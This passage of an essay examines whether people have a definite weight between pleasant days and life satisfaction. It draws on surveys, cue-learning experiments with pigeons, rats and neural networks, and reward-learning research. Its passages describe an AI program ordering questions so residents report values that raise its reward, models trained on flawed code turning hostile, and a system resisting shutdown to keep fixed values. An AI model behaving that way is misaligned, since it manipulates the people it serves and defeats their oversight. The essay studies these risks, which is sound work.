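| they are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| they are a multimillionaire in Monaco | 50% |

If most people strongly preferred reality to a simulation, most students in the first and last groups should have unplugged, but only about half did. The groups were small, so each percentage could be off by about 20 points, and the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. Even so, both percentages are far below the 84% who chose reality when they started there.

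Later versions also changed the answers. Weijers asked people to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the familiar option. Their responses split almost evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that had similar effects on experience. About half of people were willing to accept the pill, compared with under a third for the machine.

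De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, attributes people's reluctance to plug in partly to status quo bias and risk aversion. A bias distorts a preference, so each person could still have had a definite preference all along. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Contact with reality* that plugging into a machine doesn't determine how much contact with reality a person has, and that the choice also depends on the relationships and duties they would have outside it. Reversing the scenario may therefore change what people are choosing between. A student who stays in the program could be staying for friends, which would be just as good a reason to refuse to plug in.

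The experiments also put different scenarios to different people, so they can't show whether anyone's preference formed during the experiment. A better test would ask the same people about C and D several times over a few months, varying which feature they hear about first. If they had a weight all along, the effect of the first question should fade, and each person's answers should settle at the same weight whichever feature they heard about first. If they never acquire a weight, their answers should keep changing with the wording. If the first answer forms a preference, people who began with different features should keep giving different weights, even when the wording changes, and should choose differently between new pairs of lives. That result would still be ambiguous, since some people might remember their first answer and want to look consistent.

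Asking people what they wanted all along wouldn't help much, because on Armstrong's account, someone who has just formed a preference may feel that they have discovered an old one. He suggests that before contraception, people had a combined desire for sex and children, and would have given mixed answers if surveyed about which mattered. When contraception separated the two, the desire for sex survived, and people afterwards described it as what they had really valued. One of his critics thinks that the two desires were probably separate from the start, because people learned them from different rewards.

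### Who asks the question

If the order of questions can determine a person's weight, whoever chooses the order helps to choose what the person values. Suppose the city's residents acquire a weight of 0.7 if they first hear how the days feel, and 0.4 if they first hear how people look back on their lives. The program that controls the budget aims for the highest reward according to the weight the residents report. With a weight of 0.7, its best option is C, which scores 7.5, and with a weight of 0.4, its best option is D, which scores 7. The program will ask about feelings first because it can then score half a point more, even though that question isn't any fairer.

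Armstrong describes a general form of this danger, in which an AI system can choose between two questions that would lead people to give answers supporting very different rewards. If it can predict the answers, it is close to choosing its own reward and getting people to approve it. He suggests showing the system examples of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, so it can learn to avoid the manipulative ones. But a sufficiently capable system could also predict how people would label new examples, and influence those labels too. Armstrong thinks people would then have nothing left to teach it, and it would have to extend their values using its own judgement.

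Another approach is to remove the system's incentive. In 2020, Armstrong and three colleagues called a learning process "riggable" if the system's actions can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. The city's process is riggable because the expected weight is 0.7 or 0.4 depending on what the program asks. If a coin that the program can't influence decided the order for the whole city, the expected weight would be 0.55 whatever the program did. The program could no longer steer the residents, but the coin would determine what they came to value. Chang would say that a hard choice shouldn't be settled this way.

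Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, wants machines to recognise when options are on a par and leave those choices to people. In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compares people who let AI settle such choices to people who become what their parents want them to be. She also thinks that forcing a ranking on such options distorts value. Handing the choice back to the residents would stop the program from picking C on its own, but the program would still have to describe C and D to them, and it could describe the pleasant days first.

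### Paths a person could endorse

Carlsmith doubts that the matter can be settled by considering what the person would want after ideal reflection, with full information and as much time as they needed, though one might hope to avoid the asker's influence this way. In his 2021 essay "On the Limits of Idealized Values", he argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, such as giving them more facts, more intelligence or a few thousand more years to think. The resulting versions might disagree, and it is hard to see what would make one of them the authority on what the actual person values. Some might also have changed so much that the actual person wouldn't trust them. Carlsmith suspects that people eventually have to decide which kind of reflection to trust, with no further fact that determines the right choice.

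A defender of the third view can accept much of this and say that it is fine for the result to depend on the path if the person endorses that path. We already treat some ways of changing someone's mind as better than others. A person might be happy to form a view of C and D by talking to people who have lived such lives, hearing about both features and sleeping on it, but might refuse to let a salesman or a flattering chatbot shape that view. Two acceptable paths could still lead to different weights, as two good teachers could leave the same student with different tastes in music.

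Endorsement after the fact is weak evidence that a path was good, because the path may have produced the endorsement. Both groups of Druids would endorse how they came to use the word "bird", and a person whom a program had talked into loving pleasant days might be grateful to it. Endorsement beforehand is better evidence, since it comes from the person before anyone influenced the weight they give each feature. But it could also depend on how someone described the paths, and asking the person to endorse a way of describing them raises the same problem again.

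That regress would be serious if the person had to justify every step before trusting any of them. In practice, they can rule out many paths without a complete theory of good ones. Most people object to being deceived however the question is worded, so their objection isn't open to the same manipulation as their choice between C and D. Suppose, though, that the person would approve in advance of two paths, one leading to a weight of 0.7 and the other to 0.4. On this view, neither result would be a mistake. Someone still has to pick the path, and it shouldn't be the program, because it scores half a point more if the person ends up at 0.7.

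## Experiments on what learners track after training on inseparable features

The argument for the no-fact view assumes that many people who have only ever met E and L together have no leaning toward either. A realist expects most of them to have developed one, perhaps by accident. Nobody has tested this over people's whole lives, but psychologists and computer scientists have tested simpler versions. They train a learner on two cues that always occur together, then present each cue alone or put the two in conflict. If training doesn't produce a leaning, learners should respond to both cues about equally, or unpredictably.

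A learner might also form its preference during the test, as the third view suggests. Experimenters can make this less likely in animals and people by giving no rewards or corrections during the test. They can rule it out in a neural network by keeping its connections fixed after training, so that its response to the separated cues depends only on its state at the end of training.

### Pigeons and students

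In 1961 George Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a lit key. Every three minutes, the key switched between a white triangle on a red background, when pecking occasionally brought food, and a white circle on green, when pecking brought nothing. After six sessions Reynolds stopped the food and showed the two shapes and the two colours separately. One pigeon pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at the red. Vila and Monroy (2015), in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*, point out that nothing in the experiment explains why the birds differed.

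Two birds are too few to show how common this is, and later results conflict with Reynolds's. Vila and Monroy cite experiments from 1970 and 1979 in which pigeons tended to favour colour over shape. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, trained birds on the same shapes and colours. According to Vila and Monroy, Wilkie and Masson also measured how quickly the birds learned when each element was later used alone, and concluded that the birds had learned about both. So a pigeon can ignore the triangle in the first test and still have learned something about it.

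Gibson and Wasserman (2003) trained pigeons on displays where the birds could get the right answer either from which items appeared or from whether the items matched each other. The birds learned about both cues, but the identity of the items had more influence than the relation between them.

Vila and Monroy also adapted Reynolds's experiment for four psychology students, who had to find the hidden exit of a virtual temple. The exit was in the right-angled corner of a triangle, next to a purple symbol. When the experimenters tested the cues separately, all four students relied more on the symbol than on the triangle. In a second experiment, the researchers changed a physical property of the symbols, and the triangle then had more influence. Which cue people rely on can therefore depend on how noticeable each one is, even when both are equally reliable.

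In the 1960s the psychologists Thomas Trabasso and Gordon Bower developed a theory of how people choose between such cues. In a typical experiment, someone sorts pictures that vary in colour, shape and size into two groups, and hears after each one whether they were right. Colour and shape might both give the right answer every time. In the simplest version of the theory, the person tries one cue at a time, keeps it while it works, and picks again at random after an error. Suppose each pick lands on colour with probability a, on shape with probability b, and otherwise on something irrelevant. The chance of ending up with colour is then

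a / (a + b)

and the average number of picks needed is 1/(a + b). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, two thirds of people will learn colour and one third will learn shape. They will need 3.3 picks on average, compared with 5 if only colour worked. *Component learning* extends the theory to sorting into four categories, and successfully predicts how people do from how quickly other people learned each cue separately.

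The theory implies that a second reliable cue speeds up learning, and Trabasso found this in his thesis research, in which people sorted pictures of flowers. The correct answer depended on an angle in the picture, and people learned faster when colour gave the answer too. He then gave those people a harder problem that they could solve only by the angle. The earlier training helped a little if the colour had drawn attention to the angle. It hindered them slightly if the colour had appeared elsewhere on the flowers, presumably because they had been relying on the colour.

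In fuller versions of the theory, a person can try several cues at once, so chance determines whether they learn one or both. *The influence of instructions on relationships between abilities and performance*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hawaii, tested this on 96 students. Only 10 learned both cues, and changing the instructions didn't significantly raise that proportion. Another thesis, *Effect of degree of cue separation and stimulus encoding method*, had people describe the features of each picture in a fixed order. The closer the second cue was in that order to the one they learned first, the more likely they were to learn it too.

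About nine in ten of the Hawaii students therefore favored one cue, even though training didn't require it. But the task was easy, and half of them mastered it within about five trials, so they had little time to notice a second cue. Adults have had decades to notice that people with pleasant days also rate their lives highly, so it would be surprising if nine in ten of them had learned about only one of those features.

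The order of learning matters too. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, and then always presented the noise together with a light. The rats learned little about the light, though other rats that had been given the noise and light together from the start learned to fear it. Psychologists call this *blocking*. A child whose parents talked about cheerfulness for years before anyone mentioned being proud of one's life might treat E and L differently for the same reason, even if the two always occurred together.

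### Networks that keep their skills

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze. When they tested it with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (over 102 test runs, excluding those where the line blocked the way to the gem). If the designers wanted the line, Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation, rather than wandering at random, but uses them to pursue something other than its intended goal.

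To make this distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a run through the test environment is more probable if the system is pursuing some goal or if it is following a fixed pattern of behaviour with no goal. They count the run as goal misgeneralisation if it is more probable on the goal explanation and the system earns little reward. An observer can then estimate which goal the system was pursuing by the same Bayesian updating that applies to w, but behaviour that is equally probable under two goals does not help distinguish them.

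A test separates only the features that someone has thought to separate. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", but a character that runs past the coin might instead be heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues had to run further tests to find that "go right" was the better explanation.

The networks in these experiments have two parts, an *actor* that picks the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the actor learned to go right, while the critic learned to associate reward with a location. We could describe the agent's preference from either part, and the two descriptions would differ. This is like the person whose quick choices respond to pleasant days but who favours a highly rated life on reflection, except that researchers can examine both parts of the network directly.

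Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so an extra key was always worth having. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though only chests brought reward and it had more keys than it could use. Collecting keys and earning reward had never called for different behaviour in training.

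Networks can also have a consistent bias towards certain features. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, each gave the right answer every time. When the researchers then put the cues in conflict, the networks strongly favoured colour. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over age and gender. The researchers attribute these preferences to simplicity, because far more settings of a network's connections produce a simple rule than a complicated one. On this account, a network's own structure favours some features even when the training cases don't.

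### A thousand agents and three colour channels

The agent that went for the yellow gem appears to show the same bias towards colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the software in the original test shrank each picture before passing it to the network, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may sometimes have gone for the gem because the line had disappeared from its input.

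Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. This cut the processor time needed to train an agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and observe more than 10 million runs. In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines a program's random choices. The seed affected both the network's starting values and the mazes it trained on.

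The researchers tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. Agents on their way to one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counted as a full preference. The researchers also counted steps to distinguish agents without a preference from agents moving at random. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed about 96.

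Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and were just as capable as the rest. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. An observer would have concluded that the agents cared about colour after seeing only the red line, but might have concluded that many of them cared about shape after seeing only the green one.

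The explanation lies in how a computer stores a picture. It uses three grids of numbers, or *channels*, for red, green and blue, and represents yellow as red plus green. On a black background, the objects look like this in each channel:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
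| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

If the choice is between the red line and the gem, an agent that finds the yellow line by the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. If the choice is between the green line and the gem, it can see both, but only the line looks the way it did in training, so the agent seems to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red channel has the opposite pattern. What each agent tracks needn't have changed between the two choices, and "colour" and "shape" are both poor descriptions of it.

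To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it might have learned something about shape after all.

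The researchers trained a larger group of 512 agents to reach a white line, visible in all three channels, and found rare exceptions. Only one agent combined high ability with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in a single channel, though it readily went to purple ones. A group of ten agents would probably have shown neither behaviour.

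Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn anything general, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape. They also point out that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold for a model retrained with a new seed.

The agents with no preference matter most to the no-fact view, but the results don't show whether they were indifferent between the red and green lines or had no definite ranking of them at all. An agent that used both channels might have treated the lines as equally good and walked to whichever was nearer, which would be a tie, like a weight of exactly 1/2. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter could move one line further away and see how many extra steps the agent would take to reach it. If the agent always switched as soon as the other line was nearer, it would be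 acting as if the lines were tied. If the switching point varied from maze to maze with no pattern, a single weight wouldn't describe the agent's behavior.

### How a small lead grows

Many learners end up strongly favouring one of two features even when the training cases support both equally. A calculation with E and L shows how this can happen. A program that stores one number for each feature keeps whatever difference it started with. But in a network with several layers, a feature's influence is the product of several numbers. Increasing one of them has more effect when the others are already large, so the feature with more influence also gains influence faster.

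Suppose the reward is aE + bL, where a starts at one millionth and b at four fifths of that, and training proceeds in very small steps until a + b = 1. Suppose also that the factors multiplied to give a are all equal, and so are the factors multiplied to give b.

| Numbers multiplied to give each weight | What stays constant in training | Final share of the reward that depends on E |
|---|---|---|
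| 1 | a − b | 0.50 |
| 2 | a / b | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1/∛a − 1/∛b | over 0.99 |

For the last row, write a = u³ and b = v³. A small change in u changes a by 3u² times as much, so training increases u at a rate proportional to u². It increases v at a rate proportional to v², with the same multiplier, because E always equals L. As a result, 1/u and 1/v fall by equal amounts, starting from 100 and about 107.7. When 1/u has fallen to about 1, 1/v is still about 8.7, so b is only about 0.0015. C then scores far above D, although E's initial advantage was negligible and no training case justified it.

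Real networks are much more complicated, but the calculation helps show how a random seed could produce a strong preference.

Which feature a learner tracks depends less on chance when one is easier to learn than the other. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a small two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each training example is a list of +1s and −1s. The correct label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule. In nearly all the examples, the third entry equals the label. The third entry is easier to learn because it predicts the label by itself, while the first two entries are useful only together.

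LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the network learns the third entry first, and that its influence grows exponentially. Learning then slows down, because the network already gets nearly every example right by a comfortable margin. Under the formula they use for errors, the strength with which an example changes the network is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the margin, meaning how far the network's output falls on the correct side. An example with a margin of 5 has little more than 1% of the effect of one with a margin of 0. With so little pressure to change, the network hardly learns the XOR rule. As the lists get longer and the exceptions rarer, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third entry matches the label and 0% on the exceptions. It fails in this way even with roughly as much data as it would need to learn XOR if the third entry were uninformative.

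The proof assumes that exceptions exist but are very rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if exceptions make up a fixed share of the examples, the network eventually learns XOR as well, without forgetting the third entry. Separate groups of units then handle the two features. So a learner can end up tracking both, even if it learned one much earlier.

The theorem doesn't cover the case where both features are equally easy to learn, and it is unclear whether E and L are. Other people can often see a person's good mood in their face, but they usually have to ask how the person rates their life. E might therefore be easier to learn for a child learning from other people. An adult reflecting on their own life, however, might find the rating easier to recall than how most of the days felt.

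### Language models and data that fit two rules

English speakers turn "the dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. Someone who had heard questions only about short sentences, such as "the dog will bark", might instead conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, which would give "can the dog that swim will bark?" In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis trained small language models on varying mixtures of sentences and tested which rule they followed. With some mixtures, the result depended on the random seed. Some runs settled on one rule, while in others the answers to unfamiliar questions kept changing as training went on. The runs that never settled are probably the closest these experiments come to a learner with no definite preference.

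Models that differ only in their random seed can score alike on ordinary tests and still generalize differently. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained model and used the same data, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the usual kind. In the training data, a sentence usually did follow if all its words appeared in the other one, so the copies could do well by matching words. On pairs such as "the doctor saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

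Earlier training also affects which rule a model uses. Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2020) trained models on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Models pretrained on only a few million words could represent the grammatical features but tended to use the superficial rule. A model pretrained on about 30 billion words was much more likely to use the grammatical rule.

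Larger models sometimes adopt a broader rule than their training data require. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples fitted both a narrow rule about writing flawed code and a broad one about acting against people's interests. When asked unrelated questions chosen to reveal such behaviour, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

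The model trained on the flawed code still gave acceptable answers to most questions, so neither rule fully describes it. It may have learned a mixture, or it may follow the broad rule only when something in a question resembles the training examples. Its 20% rate is stable, but a person who picked C 20% of the time could either have a definite weight below 1/2 and make errors, or have a preference that changes with the wording.

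### From cues to wants

Most of the learners in these experiments had a leaning after training, which is evidence against assuming that treating two features equally leaves a learner neutral. If people resemble them, anyone who has only met lives like (5, 5) and (8, 8) will probably lean somewhat towards C or D. The experiments give less support to the idea of a single weight, because some pigeons, students and networks used both cues, and the maze agents used a colour channel that nobody had asked about. A person might likewise track something that usually accompanies both E and L, such as freedom from worry or the respect of friends, and judge C and D by how much of it they imagine in each.

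A choice between cues also doesn't necessarily show a preference. The green-channel agent passes over the red line because it can't detect it, which is different from detecting it and not caring. Someone might choose C because pleasant days are easier to picture than a sense of having lived well. If a vivid description of D changed their mind, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the description had revealed a preference or created one.

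In most of these experiments, the cues were only signs of something else the learner wanted. The pigeon pecked at the triangle to get food, and the students used colour to get the answer right. A student told that the rule was about shape would have switched without feeling any loss, but someone who wants pleasant days for their own sake wouldn't switch to L just because a teacher said L was the right answer.

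Experiments on rats provide some evidence that a cue for a reward can become desirable in itself. When a lever appears in a cage just before food arrives, some rats go to where the food will be, but others approach the lever and gnaw it, although this has no effect on the food. Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel (2009) found that both groups had learned equally well that the lever predicted food. The rats that approached the lever also worked harder than the others at a new task whose only reward was a brief appearance of the lever. The same training had made the lever itself attractive to some rats, while for others it was only a signal. Whether a rat will work for something is a test of whether it wants it, and people could be tested in a similar way. Someone who says they prefer C could be asked what they would give up to get it.

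People also bring different biases to new cases than networks do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they went by shape 96% of the time, while a standard image-recognition network did so 22% of the time. Both had learned from examples in which cats nearly always have fur. We therefore can't infer which feature a person favours from what a network does with the same examples, or the other way round.

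The biggest difference may be that people can imagine the features separately. The maze agents never saw a red line until the test, and by then nothing could change how they responded to it. A person can think about a grim but worthwhile life at any time, notice a reaction and ask whether to trust it. Many people will have done this after reading a novel or watching a parent, long before they face a choice like C or D. The learners in these experiments are therefore a better guide to unreflective habits than to considered preferences.

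## Choosing an action when the weight is unknown or does not exist

Suppose the program that controls the city's budget has to choose a life for one resident today, and the resident has only compared lives whose two scores were equal. The program can deliver C = (9, 4), D = (4, 9) or a compromise, M = (6, 6). M is slightly worse than the officials' even split of (6.5, 6.5), which is no longer available. The right choice may depend on whether the resident has an unknown weight or no weight at all.

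### If there is a weight to find

Under the first possibility, suppose every value of w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. C is worth 4 + 5w and D is worth 9 − 5w, so both average 6.5. M is worth 6 for any w. A program that maximises expected reward will therefore choose either C or D, and never M.

The program could do better by learning w first. It would then choose C whenever w was above 1/2. In those cases w averages 0.75, so C's expected reward is 7.75, and D's is the same when w is below 1/2. Learning w therefore raises the expected reward from 6.5 to 7.75. Decision theorists call this gain of 1.25 the *value of information*, and it is the most reward worth giving up to learn w. The program only needs to know which side of 1/2 w lies on, so a reliable answer to "C or D?" is worth the full 1.25. If the resident makes mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, one answer is still worth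 about 1.09.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this approach to rewards that engineers write by hand. An engineer usually has certain situations in mind and checks that the reward works in those. The paper treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, not as a definition of it. It assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standard, in the training environment:

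probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one. Suppose the engineer wrote "reward = E" after considering only lives with equal scores. "Reward = L" would have led to the same behaviour in those cases, so the written reward is no evidence for E over L.

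Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot that crosses a map of grass and dirt to reach a target. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in training. The test maps also contained lava, which one sensor registered as grass and the other as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava if it was closer than the target. A robot that used inverse reward design went to the lava less often, because it treated rewards based on either sensor as equally likely to be correct and preferred a target that both sensors detected. The method worked less well when the written reward depended on the output of a program that classified the terrain.

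Having a probability for each reward doesn't settle what to do. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising expected reward is equivalent to maximising the reward with the average weights. A program that assigns equal probability to every w would therefore make the same choices as one that fixes w at 1/2. They wanted the uncertainty to make the robot careful, so they had it pick the route whose worst-case reward, across the weights it treated as possible, was highest. Of our three lives, this rule picks M, since C and D could each be worth only 4.

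But the worst case depends on what we measure rewards against. If we score each life by how much better it is than D, then D scores 0 for every w, while C could score −5 and M could score −3, so the same rule now picks D. Scoring lives against C would make it pick C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average features from training. That choice favours M here, because a life like (5, 5) has the same reward for every w, so subtracting that reward from every score doesn't change the ranking.

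Lazzati and Metelli avoid the problem by comparing shortfalls. For each option, they find how far it could fall short of the best one under the least favourable reward in the feasible set, and they choose the option with the smallest such loss. C falls 5 short if w is 0, and D falls 5 short if w is 1. M never falls more than 3 short, so it is the choice again, wherever we put zero. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given purpose. The training cases have an uninformativeness of 3 for the choice among C, D and M, and 0 for the choice between (5, 5) and (8, 8).

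Later work has mostly tried to get more information about the true reward or to act well without it. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions it expects to learn most from. This did substantially better than the original method in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats these as evidence about one true reward. That would reveal something about w only if at least one of the environments broke the perfect correlation between E and L.

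In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from an existing way of behaving, such as the officials' even split. They allow the true reward to be any function that has a given correlation with the proxy in the cases this behaviour leads to, and train a system to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. In five test environments, their method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that optimised a single proxy and penalised departures from the existing behaviour. But the correlation does not constrain the reward in cases that never came up, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. If only (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8) have come up, those cases include M as well as C and D. Liu and colleagues also have a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption,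 the training cases fix M's reward at 6, and only the rewards of C and D remain undetermined.

All these methods assume that a true reward exists, as does the research on learning rewards from choices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also assumes this, and models the true reward as a random quantity that the system doesn't know.

### If there is no weight

If the resident has no weight, then "every value of w is equally likely" isn't a belief about anything. Averaging over w just amounts to deciding that each reading should count equally. Suppose that every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible. Here are three ways to choose without averaging:

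| | C | D | M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it best on some admissible weight? | yes | yes | no | C or D |
| Reward on the worst admissible weight | 4 | 4 | 6 | M |
| Reward if a life is only as good as its lower score, min(E, L) | 4 | 4 | 6 | M |

The first rule allows any option that is best on at least one reading. M is not best at any weight w, because C or D is always worth at least 6.5. The second rule compares options only by their worst possible result. The third replaces the weighted average with the lower-score rule mentioned earlier, on which a good life needs both features. If we also count the lower-score rule as an admissible reading, M is best on that reading, so the first rule allows it.

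The choice of action depends on the set of readings as well as the rule. If the admissible weights run only from 0.45 to 0.7, C is worth at least 6.25, and the second rule picks C over M.

A coin toss complicates the comparison further. If the program tosses a fair coin between C and D, the expected reward is

½(4 + 5w) + ½(9 − 5w) = 6.5

for every w. Before the toss, this beats M on every admissible weight, so someone who applied the worst-case rule to the toss itself would prefer it to M. Afterwards, though, the resident has a life that is worth only 4 on some reading. Similarly, if the program gave C to half the city and D to the other half, the average would be 6.5 as long as the same weight applied to everyone. If the worst weight applied to each resident separately, the average would be 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced a similar choice between assuming one worst weight for the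 robot's whole route and assuming a new one at each step. The second was more cautious and worked better in their tests, perhaps because it depended less on sampling exactly the right set of weights.

### What the 1.25 measures

Stuart Armstrong proposed a formula for detecting reward splintering. Each reward function r that could explain the training data gets a share f(r), which is larger the better r fits and the simpler it is. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the system could achieve by maximising r. The measure is then

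Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

where Σ means adding up over all the reward functions. The first term lets the system choose separately for each function and averages the results. The second makes it choose once, using the average of the functions. If the shares add up to 1 and we spread them evenly over w, the first term is 7.75. The average function has w = 1/2, so the second term is 6.5, and the difference is 1.25.

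Armstrong's measure is calculated the same way as the value of information. When one of the functions is true and the shares are probabilities, it is the amount a system should expect to gain by learning which function is true. If one option is best under every function, the measure is zero, because knowing the true reward wouldn't change the choice.

But the formula doesn't require any of the functions to be true. If the resident has no weight, the 7.75 is an average over different choices, each judged by a different standard, and we couldn't achieve it by learning more about the resident. The 1.25 then measures how strongly the readings conflict, given the shares we assigned them. If we gave half the share to E alone and half to L alone, because they are the simplest readings, it would be 2.5. Someone who thinks w exists would have to change a belief that could be right or wrong to move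 from 1.25 to 2.5, whereas without a w the move only changes how we count the readings.

It might still be worth asking the resident, who could form a weight by thinking about the question and then be glad to have a life that suits it. But the benefit would come from giving the resident a preference rather than finding one. The program could also get more than 1.25 by steering the resident toward a weight of 0 or 1, since its best option would then be worth 9 to them.

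### Conservatism and its cost

When the measure passes some threshold, Armstrong suggests that a system should ask people for more information or become conservative. One conservative method is a *smooth minimum*, which lies between the average reward and the worst one. For example, a system could score each life by

−ln(average over w of e^(−reward))

This gives C and D about 5.6 each and M exactly 6, so the system would choose M.

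The argument for caution is that optimisers can greatly damage whatever they don't measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and a proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. Maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on those features could have gone to the ones the proxy includes. The city's program did something similar when it cut L from 6.5 to 4 to increase E.

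That is harmful only if the omitted features matter enough. Neth's condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every achievable outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, which can be incomplete, so it doesn't presuppose an exact utility function. I find it plausible for many things people value. But it doesn't follow from the weighted averages of E and L, since with a weight of 0.7, C scores 7.5 and the officials' even split scores only 6.5. Under min(E, L), C is clearly worse. So the case for caution is much stronger if a good life needs some of each feature than if one can fully make up for the other.

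Neth also considers stopping the optimiser as soon as things start to get worse. This requires people to notice, which is hard when the harm is delayed or has other possible causes. If w is indeterminate, there may also be no fact about whether things are getting worse as the optimiser moves from (6.5, 6.5) towards C, so there would be no point at which people should obviously stop it.

Conservatism can also sacrifice gains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will miss a giant pot of gold as well as the lava. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a broader objection to a system Armstrong had described, which treats human values as fuzzy even given complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains. Dai replied that such a system might use enormous resources to satisfy values that people could have had but don't.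 If the resident's weight is really 1, choosing M gives up a third of the 9 points that C would have brought, only to guard against a weight nobody has. Such losses could be vast across everything a powerful system might do.

Armstrong accepted that there would be a loss but thought it could be worth it to avoid a likely disaster, especially if extra resources bring less and less benefit. For example, if value grows with the square root of resources, losing a third of the resources reduces value by only about 18%. Dai also argued that people would need a way to shut the system down once they understood their values better. A system with fixed fuzzy values would have reason to resist, because people's clearer values would no longer match its own. If people did have a reliable way to shut it down, he argued, most of their safety would come from that.

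Dai's argument assumes that people have real values for the system to miss. If the resident has no weight, M's 3-point shortfall at w = 1 is a shortfall on only one reading. But part of the objection still applies. If the admissible weights run from 0.45 to 0.7, a program that guards against a weight of 0, which doesn't fit the resident at all, would choose M even though C is better on every admissible reading.

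### Acting on one reading

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory that refuses to compromise. It uses an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which a man called Alpha enters a machine that changes him so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still him. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs him a last party now and will make Omega rich. Alpha cares only about himself, and values the outcomes like this:

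| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine had a 50% chance of replacing Alpha with someone else, investing would average 0 and refusing would average −40, so he should invest. But when it is indeterminate whether the machine replaces him, neither column has a probability.

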